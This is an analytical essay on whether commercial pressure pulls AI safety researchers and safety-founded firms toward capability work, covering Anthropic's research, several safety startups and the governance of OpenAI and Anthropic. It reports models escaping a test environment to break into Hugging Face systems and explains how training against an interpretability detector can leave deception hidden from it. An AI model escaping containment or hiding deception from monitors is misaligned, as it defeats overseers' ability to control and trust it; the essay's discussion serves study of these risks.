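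The account comes from one person, but it includes an admission that most former employees would have no reason to invent. The commenter's training and caution still keep them from saying much more about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories.

By August 2026 the public position was very different. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". But researchers do not have the same freedom to speak as executives. In November, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same complaint.

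Talking about extreme risks can also suit a company. In an interview republished by Inbox.lv, Hunter-Torricke, a former DeepMind communications executive, recalled months of work on an international AI summit. He felt that technology companies had pushed it towards speculative and technical risks and away from AI's effects on societies. If he is right, more open discussion of catastrophe doesn't by itself show that staff can raise any concern they have.

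### Credit for work that nobody did

Kulveit's main objection to Ngo is that hardly anyone rewards restraint. He believes that publishing his group's ideas for getting more out of language models might have made the group larger and its members richer and better known. Instead, the group struggled to keep people and raise money between 2023 and 2025, although its funding has increased since.

Ngo makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he holds up as a model of integrity for the way he left OpenAI. People listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and Ngo would then have had no reason to mention them. Ngo accepts that his own readers also pay attention partly because of where he used to work.

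It is hard to reward researchers for withholding dangerous ideas, because anyone can claim to have done so and the claim is hard to verify. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each idea, which would keep the idea secret but let the author prove later that they had it. Another had considered this and decided that writing up an idea well enough to count as proof would take too much effort and might require experiments. Even such proof would show only that someone had an idea, which may be a small part of making an advance.

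It is also unclear how much restraint achieves. A researcher, apparently Gao, pressed the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method became standard anyway, and the researcher now doubts that keeping quiet made a difference. Ngo still counts such choices as evidence of character. He would rather have a small community that notices them than a large one that rewards only visible achievements.

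The lack of credit for declining to pursue an idea probably affects every kind of organisation. A nonprofit has to show its funders results, and a university group needs papers. Researchers at a frontier laboratory have a further reason to go ahead, because the idea might be worth a great deal of money.

### Rationalisation or honest disagreement

A commenter named Lukas objected that the people Ngo criticises never denied that speeding up AI was harmful. They thought other benefits could outweigh the harm, so showing that they had reasoned badly would require some estimate of the harm and benefits. Ngo answered that nobody can estimate either reliably, and that he was judging the quality of the arguments instead. Lukas agreed that this could work if the arguments were so poor, or changed so much over time, that rationalisation explained them better than an honest attempt to weigh the effects,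 but he was not convinced that Christiano's defence of RLHF was that bad.

Inferring motives from outcomes is risky, as Ngo's retracted criticism of Amodei over the scaling laws paper shows. Ngo had no inside information and inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the work's leader and senior author. One mistake doesn't refute the essay, but Ngo relies on similar inferences elsewhere.

Sincere disagreement, rather than self-deception, can explain much of the same behaviour. One commenter described two views that make capability gains seem less worrying. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research will mind less if today's work advances capability faster than alignment. And someone who cares more about how good the future is, if humanity survives, than about raising the odds of survival may accept more risk.

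The job could also have produced those beliefs, so it helps to know what people thought before they were hired. Christiano published his basic reasons for RLHF two years before joining OpenAI full-time, which counts strongly against the idea that he got them from the company. Amodei wrote little in public about his views in those years, so outsiders can't check this for him.

Some people enjoy capability work. A commenter who remembers Amodei's early interest in machine learning describes him staying up late to write code and saying he might be really good at it. Another thinks many people in AI safety are, at heart, more excited than repelled by AI, and so are delighted by each advance. People with this enthusiasm would also bring it to a university or a nonprofit. If it explains why safety researchers did capability work, then the company would not deserve much of the blame, except that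 a company can offer an enthusiast far more computing power.

The departures of Christiano and Jacob Hilton for a small theory group are awkward for Ngo's theory. Ngo replied that people gain less and less from staying at a frontier laboratory after a few years, so it is not very surprising when some leave. That is plausible, but if both staying and leaving fit the theory, careers are weak evidence for or against it. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). One could see the move as a return to power or as an attempt to restrain it, but he has not been silent about the danger this time. Around when he joined, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

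Yudkowsky's praise for OpenAI's paper on learning to summarize from human feedback is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he had no career at OpenAI to protect. He was pleased that the researchers had predicted, before measuring it, that their method would break down.

Critics of the laboratories respond to incentives too. One commenter suspected that Ngo's contrarian views have brought him more respect and status than he had at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that readers should be more sceptical because he recommends sacrifice from a position he owes partly to OpenAI's money and prestige. Different social circles approve of different views. In Habryka's circle, having worked at a laboratory, especially on capability, counts heavily against someone. Another commenter described a larger professional network whose members treat laboratory staff as rich and expert.

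Researchers also choose projects to win approval at organisations that sell nothing. A commenter described junior researchers who copied a respected group's projects without understanding the reasons for them. Short grants and training programmes made this worse, because people felt they had to start building something by their third day. This copying wastes effort, but at a nonprofit it doesn't automatically lead towards a better product. Following fashion at a frontier laboratory often does, because many of the colleagues whose approval matters are building one.

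Ngo wants the community to treat any appeal to a hard-to-check counterfactual as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising a boss's harmful research strategy. One reply was that this would require too much conformity and rule out too many good projects. A less drastic proposal in the essay is that people say in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit publicly when one turns out to be false. Marks has come close to this by saying that he would have made the same choices as Christiano in the same circumstances, and that he should change what he works on if those choices made things worse overall.

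## Companies founded to work on safety

In 2021, seven people led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. If commercial pressure on safety research came mainly from having the wrong leaders, a company run by people who had left OpenAI over safety should have escaped it.

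Anthropic began in unusually good conditions for working on safety. It had a safety team before it had a product. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded work on AI risk, led its first investment round. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and it set up a trust to help choose its board. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees and had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

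### A laboratory that resembled a product

Anthropic explained its approach before it had a product to sell. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers who could study alignment directly should do so unless they had a good reason not to. Researchers used to have such a reason, because no general and highly capable AI system existed, but it no longer applied once there were large language models. People can ask a general assistant for anything, so it can go wrong in many more ways than a system that only writes summaries. Researchers can also compare several alignment methods on the same model.

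"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", a 2021 paper from Anthropic, called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Under this definition, any improvement in helpfulness counts as progress on alignment, including improvements that customers would pay for. The definition is reasonable, since an assistant that ignored every request would not be doing what its users intend. But it also meant that Anthropic's alignment researchers were building something close to a commercial chatbot before the company had any customers.

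Their simplest method was to place 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. This made models choose better answers on the team's alignment tests, and larger models improved more. The added conversations made small models worse at other tasks but had little effect on large ones. The team also compared training models to imitate good answers with training them on preferences between answers. Learning from preferences worked much better when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as summaries can, but made little difference on pass-or-fail tasks such as writing code that runs. They reduced the number of human comparisons needed by first training on votes and edits from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

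A company with no interest in safety could have used all of this to build a better chatbot. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons might help others improve capability, but argued that nobody can make machine learning safe without understanding why it works.

Anthropic's researchers also wrote down that they expected one of two outcomes. Either they would fail for specific technical reasons, which they would describe for other researchers, or they would satisfy themselves that they had aligned current models and then test whether the methods also worked in stronger ones. They thought persistent failure would be a good argument for more caution about scaling up. This is better than most of what RLHF's defenders wrote, because it is dated and came before the results. However, the researchers did not name a result that would make Anthropic stop.

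### Replacing human judgements of harm

A year later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a way to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not cautious, and gave it requests such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer using a principle from a short written list (the "constitution"), and rewrote it. After several rounds of this, the researchers trained a model on the final versions.

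The new model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge estimated which one fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these estimates and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning. If the judge gave answer A a 70% chance of being better, training used the 70%, which worked much better than treating A as the certain winner. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its estimates were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

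The paper gives four motives. The researchers wanted to learn how AI could help people supervise AI, and to replace tens of thousands of human judgements, too many for anyone to read through, with a readable list. They also wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of dodging the question, and a way to change its behaviour without collecting new human judgements each time. The last two goals would also appeal to any product team, because the chatbot would dodge fewer questions and cost less to retrain.

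Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback, partly because the instructions had changed. The older human judgements had rewarded evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished models had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This put the models trained on the older judgements at a disadvantage. With too much training, the new assistant also became preachy and began telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

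Bai and colleagues warned that their method made it easier for anyone, including people with bad intentions, to train a model to behave as they wished, and that it could lead developers to release systems that people had hardly observed. Anthropic had no commercial chatbot yet, so customers did not cause these side effects. Being a company mattered mainly because few universities could have trained a model with 52 billion parameters in 2022.

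### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers in the same month as the statement, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

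Anthropic, then a young company with investors, gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, while OpenAI, with similar technology, took it. This is good evidence that a founding purpose can change a decision. However, Anthropic is the main source for its own motives, and a company whose chatbot was not ready might have given the same explanation.

The restraint was also limited in scope. Anthropic waited because Claude would have been ahead of anything the public could use, and that reason no longer applied once ChatGPT was out. A company that follows a rule against releasing first can still release second, use that release to raise money, and end up in the lead.

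In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented the largest version as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most standard tests. Some people in AI safety complained that they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic had made no such promise in public, but it had encouraged the expectation by saying in a 2023 statement that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

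### From studying the frontier to leading it

Anthropic's early reasons for needing powerful models concerned research. In 2021 its researchers wanted a general assistant to study. In 2022 they argued that AI could keep supervising other AI only if the supervisor's abilities kept up with the other system's. In its 2023 statement, the company added that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. These reasons support having models about as capable as the best, but they don't require Anthropic's models to be the best.

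Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt it. He writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few had done so, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice. The effect is stronger for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to be in front, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

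Competition plausibly spreads safety practices sometimes. But it should also spread capability, and probably faster, since a company losing customers to a better model knows why without hearing it from recruits. A list of Anthropic's safety practices, with the dates other companies adopted them, would be better evidence that such practices spread than an anecdote about recruitment. Amodei also compares the present with a world without Anthropic, which is an easier comparison for the company than a world in which the same people had worked only on safety.

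It is harder to say whether his reasoning changed over time. He dates the theory to the company's founding, and very little in the 2021 and 2022 papers contradicts him. But the argument for studying powerful models appeared in print first, and the argument for leading the field became prominent when Anthropic was able to do so.

Many former allies have lost patience with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued the day before the share sale, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but does not name the pledges. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed. Geoffrey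 Irving signed, as did a co-founder of Hugging Face and a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, so some signatories have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

### What a six-week delay costs

Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces, for discussion, Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted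 the delay.

Some coverage confused this with two other measures. Passages quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* show that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the controls. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this wait is an experiment.

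The reassignment of staff may be the most relevant measure here, because it is the opposite of the shift critics describe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These staff are a small share of the company's 5,000 employees but probably a much larger share of those who can train a frontier model. However, much of their new work may be on deployed products, and security and misuse filters protect the business as well as the public.

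Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how far the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities worldwide. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the lost time can be made up because research on better methods continues during the delay.

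| Measure | Forecast delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for capability research, throughout the period of rapid automation | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| Companies must wait 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

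Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic's loss matters more as evidence about organisational form, because it shows what the company will give up. But safety depends more on how long dangerous systems are delayed, and Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development.

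It is unclear whether the delay set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be dangerous because someone inside the company would report it. A third pointed to the reassigned staff. Records of how Anthropic used its computing power between November and January would settle the question.

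Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may value caution, or they may have thought the delay was too short to hurt. One morning's trading can't show which, but it is evidence against the assumption that shareholders will punish any delay for safety. Anthropic had also just raised more money in its first share sale than any company before it, so it could afford to wait more easily than at almost any other time.

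### Four smaller firms

Anthropic planned to train large models from the beginning, so it is hard to use as a test of whether safety companies drift into capability research. Smaller firms started with narrower purposes.

Conjecture began in London in 2022 as a venture-backed alignment research company. Connor Leahy and several of its other early staff came from the open research group EleutherAI. It adopted a policy of keeping potentially dangerous findings secret for safety reasons, which few companies do. In 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription tool, and proposed building AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps that people can follow. Transcribing meetings has little to do with alignment, so Verbalize was a move away from the company's original purpose, though not towards frontier models. Leahy himself has moved away from capability work altogether. *The MisAnthropic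 Statement* lists him as Conjecture's former chief executive and as US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence.

Ought was a nonprofit that studied whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into parts, with each person seeing only one part. These experiments used people to test the idea behind iterated amplification. Ought then built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds papers and extracts information from them, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation. Ought's researchers had argued that trust in AI systems should rest on reasoning steps that people can check, and Elicit kept some of this by linking its answers to the papers. But work on the product replaced the experiments, which had been Ought's original purpose.

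Elicit relies largely on models that other companies train, so its effect on capability is probably small. In the discussion of *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Oliver Habryka, usually a severe critic of AI companies, was unsure whether Elicit's overall effect was good or bad, but he doubted that it was making the world much worse or bringing powerful AI much closer. Elicit's drift therefore did little harm, except perhaps that nobody did the oversight research.

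Goodfire was founded in 2024 to sell interpretability tools, which let developers see and adjust what happens inside a model. In early 2026 it promoted using interpretability to shape a model during training as well as to inspect it afterwards. Critics objected that this could teach models to hide what the tools look for.

Suppose a model makes 100 false statements in a test, and a detector that reads its internal activity catches 90 of them. Developers then train the model not to set off the detector. Of those 90 statements, 80 become true, while 10 stay false but take a form that the detector misses. The model now makes 20 false statements, and the detector catches none of them. Customers will like the more accurate product, but if the detector was meant to reveal a model that deliberately deceives people, the developers can no longer use it for that.

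Developers can reduce this danger by keeping other detectors out of training and using them only for checks. Supporters can also fairly argue that a method for choosing what a model learns would greatly help alignment. Goodfire is hard to classify because it still works on interpretability, but the use of interpretability that most directly improves models could also make inspecting them less reliable.

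On the evidence so far, Apollo Research has not drifted into capability research. It started in 2023 to test whether AI models deceive their developers, and operated under another organisation's charitable status. It has since become a public benefit corporation and is building products that monitor and control AI coding agents. A customer who wants to know whether an agent is about to delete a database needs much the same monitoring as a researcher who wants to know whether it is scheming. Apollo has also continued its research, including the experiment on OpenAI's o3 model in July 2026.

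### When customers want what safety needs

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explained the change in *The case for AGI safety products*. In his view, a company should sell a safety product only if improving it for customers also makes the most advanced AI systems safer. He also thinks the product should speed up safety work more than other work, and that there should be a clear reason to expect it to help with systems that can automate research.

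This depends on two assumptions. The first is that lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which Hobbhahn expects because he thinks those models will be larger versions of the current kind. The second is that the problems customers pay to solve resemble the dangerous ones. For instance, access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned model. Hobbhahn says that someone who rejects the first assumption, perhaps because they think alignment needs theoretical breakthroughs, should not be convinced by the rest of his argument.

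Suppose a nonprofit has $2 million a year and 80% of its work helps with future systems, so it does $1.6 million of useful work. A company with $10 million a year for similar research would do more useful work if only a little over 16% of its work helped with future systems. But this assumes the rest of the company's work does no harm. If every dollar of the rest did 20 cents' worth of harm by speeding up capability, the company would need more than 30% of its work to help before it did more net good than the nonprofit.

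Hobbhahn thinks companies can raise money faster than nonprofits, and that safety research will need the money. He guessed that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. A company's customers also supply real failures to learn from. A team that tests its monitor only on invented cases may never discover that the monitor misses the most common way agents go wrong.

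In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, the consulting firm AE Studio argues more broadly that when a problem is too large for anyone to tell whether they are making progress, a smaller problem with paying customers at least provides a signal. The firm accepts that this signal is indirect, because it shows what customers think rather than whether alignment has improved. It also cites its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capability.

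Critics object that companies founded to work on safety will speed up AI. Defenders of these companies answer that far more people already work on capability than on alignment, so a few start-ups will make a negligible difference. That is true of most start-ups, but it would also have been true of Anthropic in 2021, when it had seven founders and no product. Investors fund start-ups in the hope that one of them will become enormous, and the effect of that one on capability would not be negligible.

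### How a safety company gets pulled sideways

Hobbhahn also describes how commercial pressure can pull these companies away from safety work. A company might begin by selling safety evaluations to frontier laboratories, then find that the same laboratories will pay more for capability evaluations and for reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which they train their models). Another might build tools to monitor agents for dangerous behaviour, then discover that customers would rather use them to find out why an agent is slow or unreliable. A third might find that there are too few laboratories to sustain its business, and start serving ordinary businesses, learning nothing about advanced AI from their problems.

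Each of these moves has a plausible justification. Selling training environments brings in money that could pay for more safety work, and a team that builds monitors for ordinary faults may get better at building monitors of every kind. Hobbhahn thinks such arguments are sometimes true but that it is very hard to tell when, and he worries about his own motivated reasoning.

One reader of his essay thought he was too worried about this. The reader argued that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, so founders should build whatever sells and return a year later, with more money and a larger team, to build the safety product. This is good advice for staying in business, but it is incomplete as a safety plan because by then the company has employees who joined to work on the first product, customers who depend on it and investors who expect it to grow. Founders could partly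 address this by announcing in advance when they will return to the safety product and how much they will spend on it.

The founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, opened the discussion of net-positive start-ups. After three years of thinking about which companies would help, the founder still got opposite answers from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month apart. People described evaluations as either useful or free work for the laboratories, and automated research as either essential or just capability work. Coordinal had been moving towards becoming a nonprofit for about two months, but the founder was not sure this was right.

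Hobbhahn thinks companies should not do some kinds of work at all, such as alignment theory and most AI governance. Neither has an obvious customer, he argues, so a company that attempted them would soon have to do something else. This limits how far safety companies could replace other organisations, even if none of them drifted away from safety work.

### Which products depend on capability

One way to sort safety products is to separate those that would make a customer's model safer even if it never became more capable from those that would not.

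| Product | How it could improve safety | Does it need to raise capability to do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control of AI agents | Catches harmful actions and stops them | No |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults) | Finds faults before attackers or users do | No |
| Security for model weights and computer systems | Keeps models away from thieves and limits what they can reach | No |
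| Interpretability used for inspection | Reveals what a model has learned | No |
| Interpretability used in training | Removes unwanted behaviour | Not always, but customers will mostly want it to |
| AI research assistants | Help people reason better about safety | Yes |
| Automated safety researchers | Do safety research themselves | Yes |
| Frontier models sold to influence other companies | Give their maker more say over industry practice | Yes |

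Capability evaluations can reveal dangers, but reinforcement learning environments built to sell better models do not belong in the table. These environments help safety only if the company spends the profits on safety work.

A safety product can advance capabilities indirectly, even if it doesn't need to make models more capable. A bank that did not trust AI agents with its accounts may start using them once it can buy a good monitor, and its payments then help to fund the next model. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay welcomed this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that alignment work makes AI more valuable and so gives companies a reason to pay for it. RLHF may have had the same effect by removing an obstacle to selling chatbots. Unlike a transcription tool or a faster model, though, the monitor also catches harmful actions.

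This sorting explains the five cases better than the founders' sincerity does. Apollo sells something that can work without making anyone's model more capable. Conjecture's transcription tool had little to do with safety from the start. Elicit becomes more useful as its models improve, and Goodfire's tools can serve either safety or capability research. Anthropic's plan for influencing its rivals works best if Anthropic has the strongest model.

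### The firms that nobody counts

These five firms are a poor sample of all the companies founded to work on safety, since they are well known partly because they survived long enough to attract attention. Suppose founders start 20 safety companies, of which ten keep to their original purpose and ten turn to whatever sells. If two of the first group and six of the second survive, 75% of the survivors will have drifted, compared with half of the original 20. An observer who looked only at the survivors would overestimate how often safety companies drift, because the ones that kept to their purpose failed more often.

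That would still be bad news about markets, but the remedy would be investors willing to wait longer for returns, rather than stronger commitments to keep founders from drifting away from safety. The error can also run the other way, because a firm that stops working on safety may drop out of the discussion, making the firms that continue look more typical than they are.

Sweeping judgements about these companies are hard to defend, even for the people who make them. Two participants in the discussion of net-positive start-ups judged such companies without measuring their effects. One wrote that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then called this too general and limited the claim to companies that build general frontier models. This participant allowed that narrow ones with almost no chance of speeding up general AI were probably beneficial. The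 other counted Goodfire, Conjecture and the security firm Gray Swan as good for safety, and Anthropic as debatable.

Investors who specialise in AI safety could assemble a much better sample. They know which companies asked them for money, what each founder promised to work on, and which companies closed without anybody writing about them.

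## Whether ownership and legal structure resist commercial pressure

Founders who expect commercial pressure can try to limit it by writing a safety purpose into their company's legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried four ways of doing this between them.

| Device | What power it gives, and to whom | Does it reach the choice of research projects? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling nonprofit (OpenAI) | A charity's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Only through the executives whom those directors oversee |
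| Capped returns (OpenAI, from 2019 to 2025) | Nobody gains power, but investors and staff give up profits above a limit | No, though a cap might weaken the motive to favour products |
| Public benefit corporation (both) | Directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and decide the balance themselves | It lets directors fund unprofitable research but doesn't make them |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic) | Trustees who own no shares choose most of the board | Only through the executives whom those directors oversee |

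None of these structures gives an outsider a direct say over which proposals a research director accepts. OpenAI's managers turned down requests from the Superalignment team for computing power in 2023 and 2024, while a nonprofit had full legal control of the company.

Public benefit status probably changes the least. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) both doubt that it adds much. In Delaware, whose law governs most American start-ups, courts already let directors of ordinary companies spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it will help shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that justification. But members of the public can't sue them for neglecting the public purpose, and shareholders have little reason to sue over a profitable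 product. The status therefore protects directors who want to pay for alignment theory but puts hardly any pressure on others to do so.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose backers had promised $1 billion in donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions more for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest investor and supplied the computing power.

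OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave too. Investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not use it without risking the company.

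In late 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company and hold shares in it instead, reportedly because investors wanted a simpler structure. AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates signed a public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI revised it and completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

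OpenAI's restructure removed its profit caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. This gives the Foundation its own conflict of interest, because even unselfish directors could want the company to grow so that the Foundation can make more charitable grants.

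The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the plan go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that grew out of the letter, considers the most important to be the rule that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

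The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee's limited power may be more useful than the much greater power that failed in 2023. Staff and investors can accept a late model, so they have no reason to threaten the company over it.

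But a power over releases cannot prevent every harm that arises during research. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models, so a veto on their release could not have prevented the attack. Employees had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

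The committee's authority may extend beyond releases. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and Not For Private Gain interpreted the 2025 agreements as giving the nonprofit approval rights over safety and security decisions generally. OpenAI has not published its definition of such decisions, so they could include how much computing power goes to alignment, or little beyond the final checks on a finished model.

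The committee may also lack the means to use a broad power. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that it had its own staff, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so on nearly every question the same people acted for both the nonprofit and the company.

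### Christiano joins the board

Later that month Paul Christiano became the second director of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, who was not also a director of the company. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. The Foundation also put Christiano on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

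In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He added that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

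Reactions were mixed. One critic, who had also worked with OpenAI, wrote that the connection had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with low integrity. Another thought it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI, because the company would turn it into capability progress, but found a board seat defensible and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the role stopped being useful. A third pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally, which a power to delay releases does not prevent.

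Christiano has technical knowledge that most directors lack, and he told commenters that he owns no OpenAI shares. His appointment is a fair test of whether a well-informed director can influence research. If the committee starts asking how OpenAI divides its computing power, and gets answers, the nonprofit's control will extend well beyond launches.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose some of its directors. The trustees own no shares in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Under the original design, the Trust would elect one of five directors and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now choose four of seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published before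 Anthropic sold shares to the public.

The directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust lose their majority of votes if one of their seats is empty. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board. But by October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats was empty, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

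The share sale also gave Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). That is enough for them to elect the other three directors. The sale brought a new check on the Trust too, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. For one of the Trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or its removal of a director without cause, and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

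These arrangements protect Anthropic well against outside investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Shareholders who run out of patience can sell, but they can't vote out the founders. The structure offers less protection if the founders come to favour growth too much, because the Trust would have to resist the people who run the company, hold most of the votes and know far more about its research.

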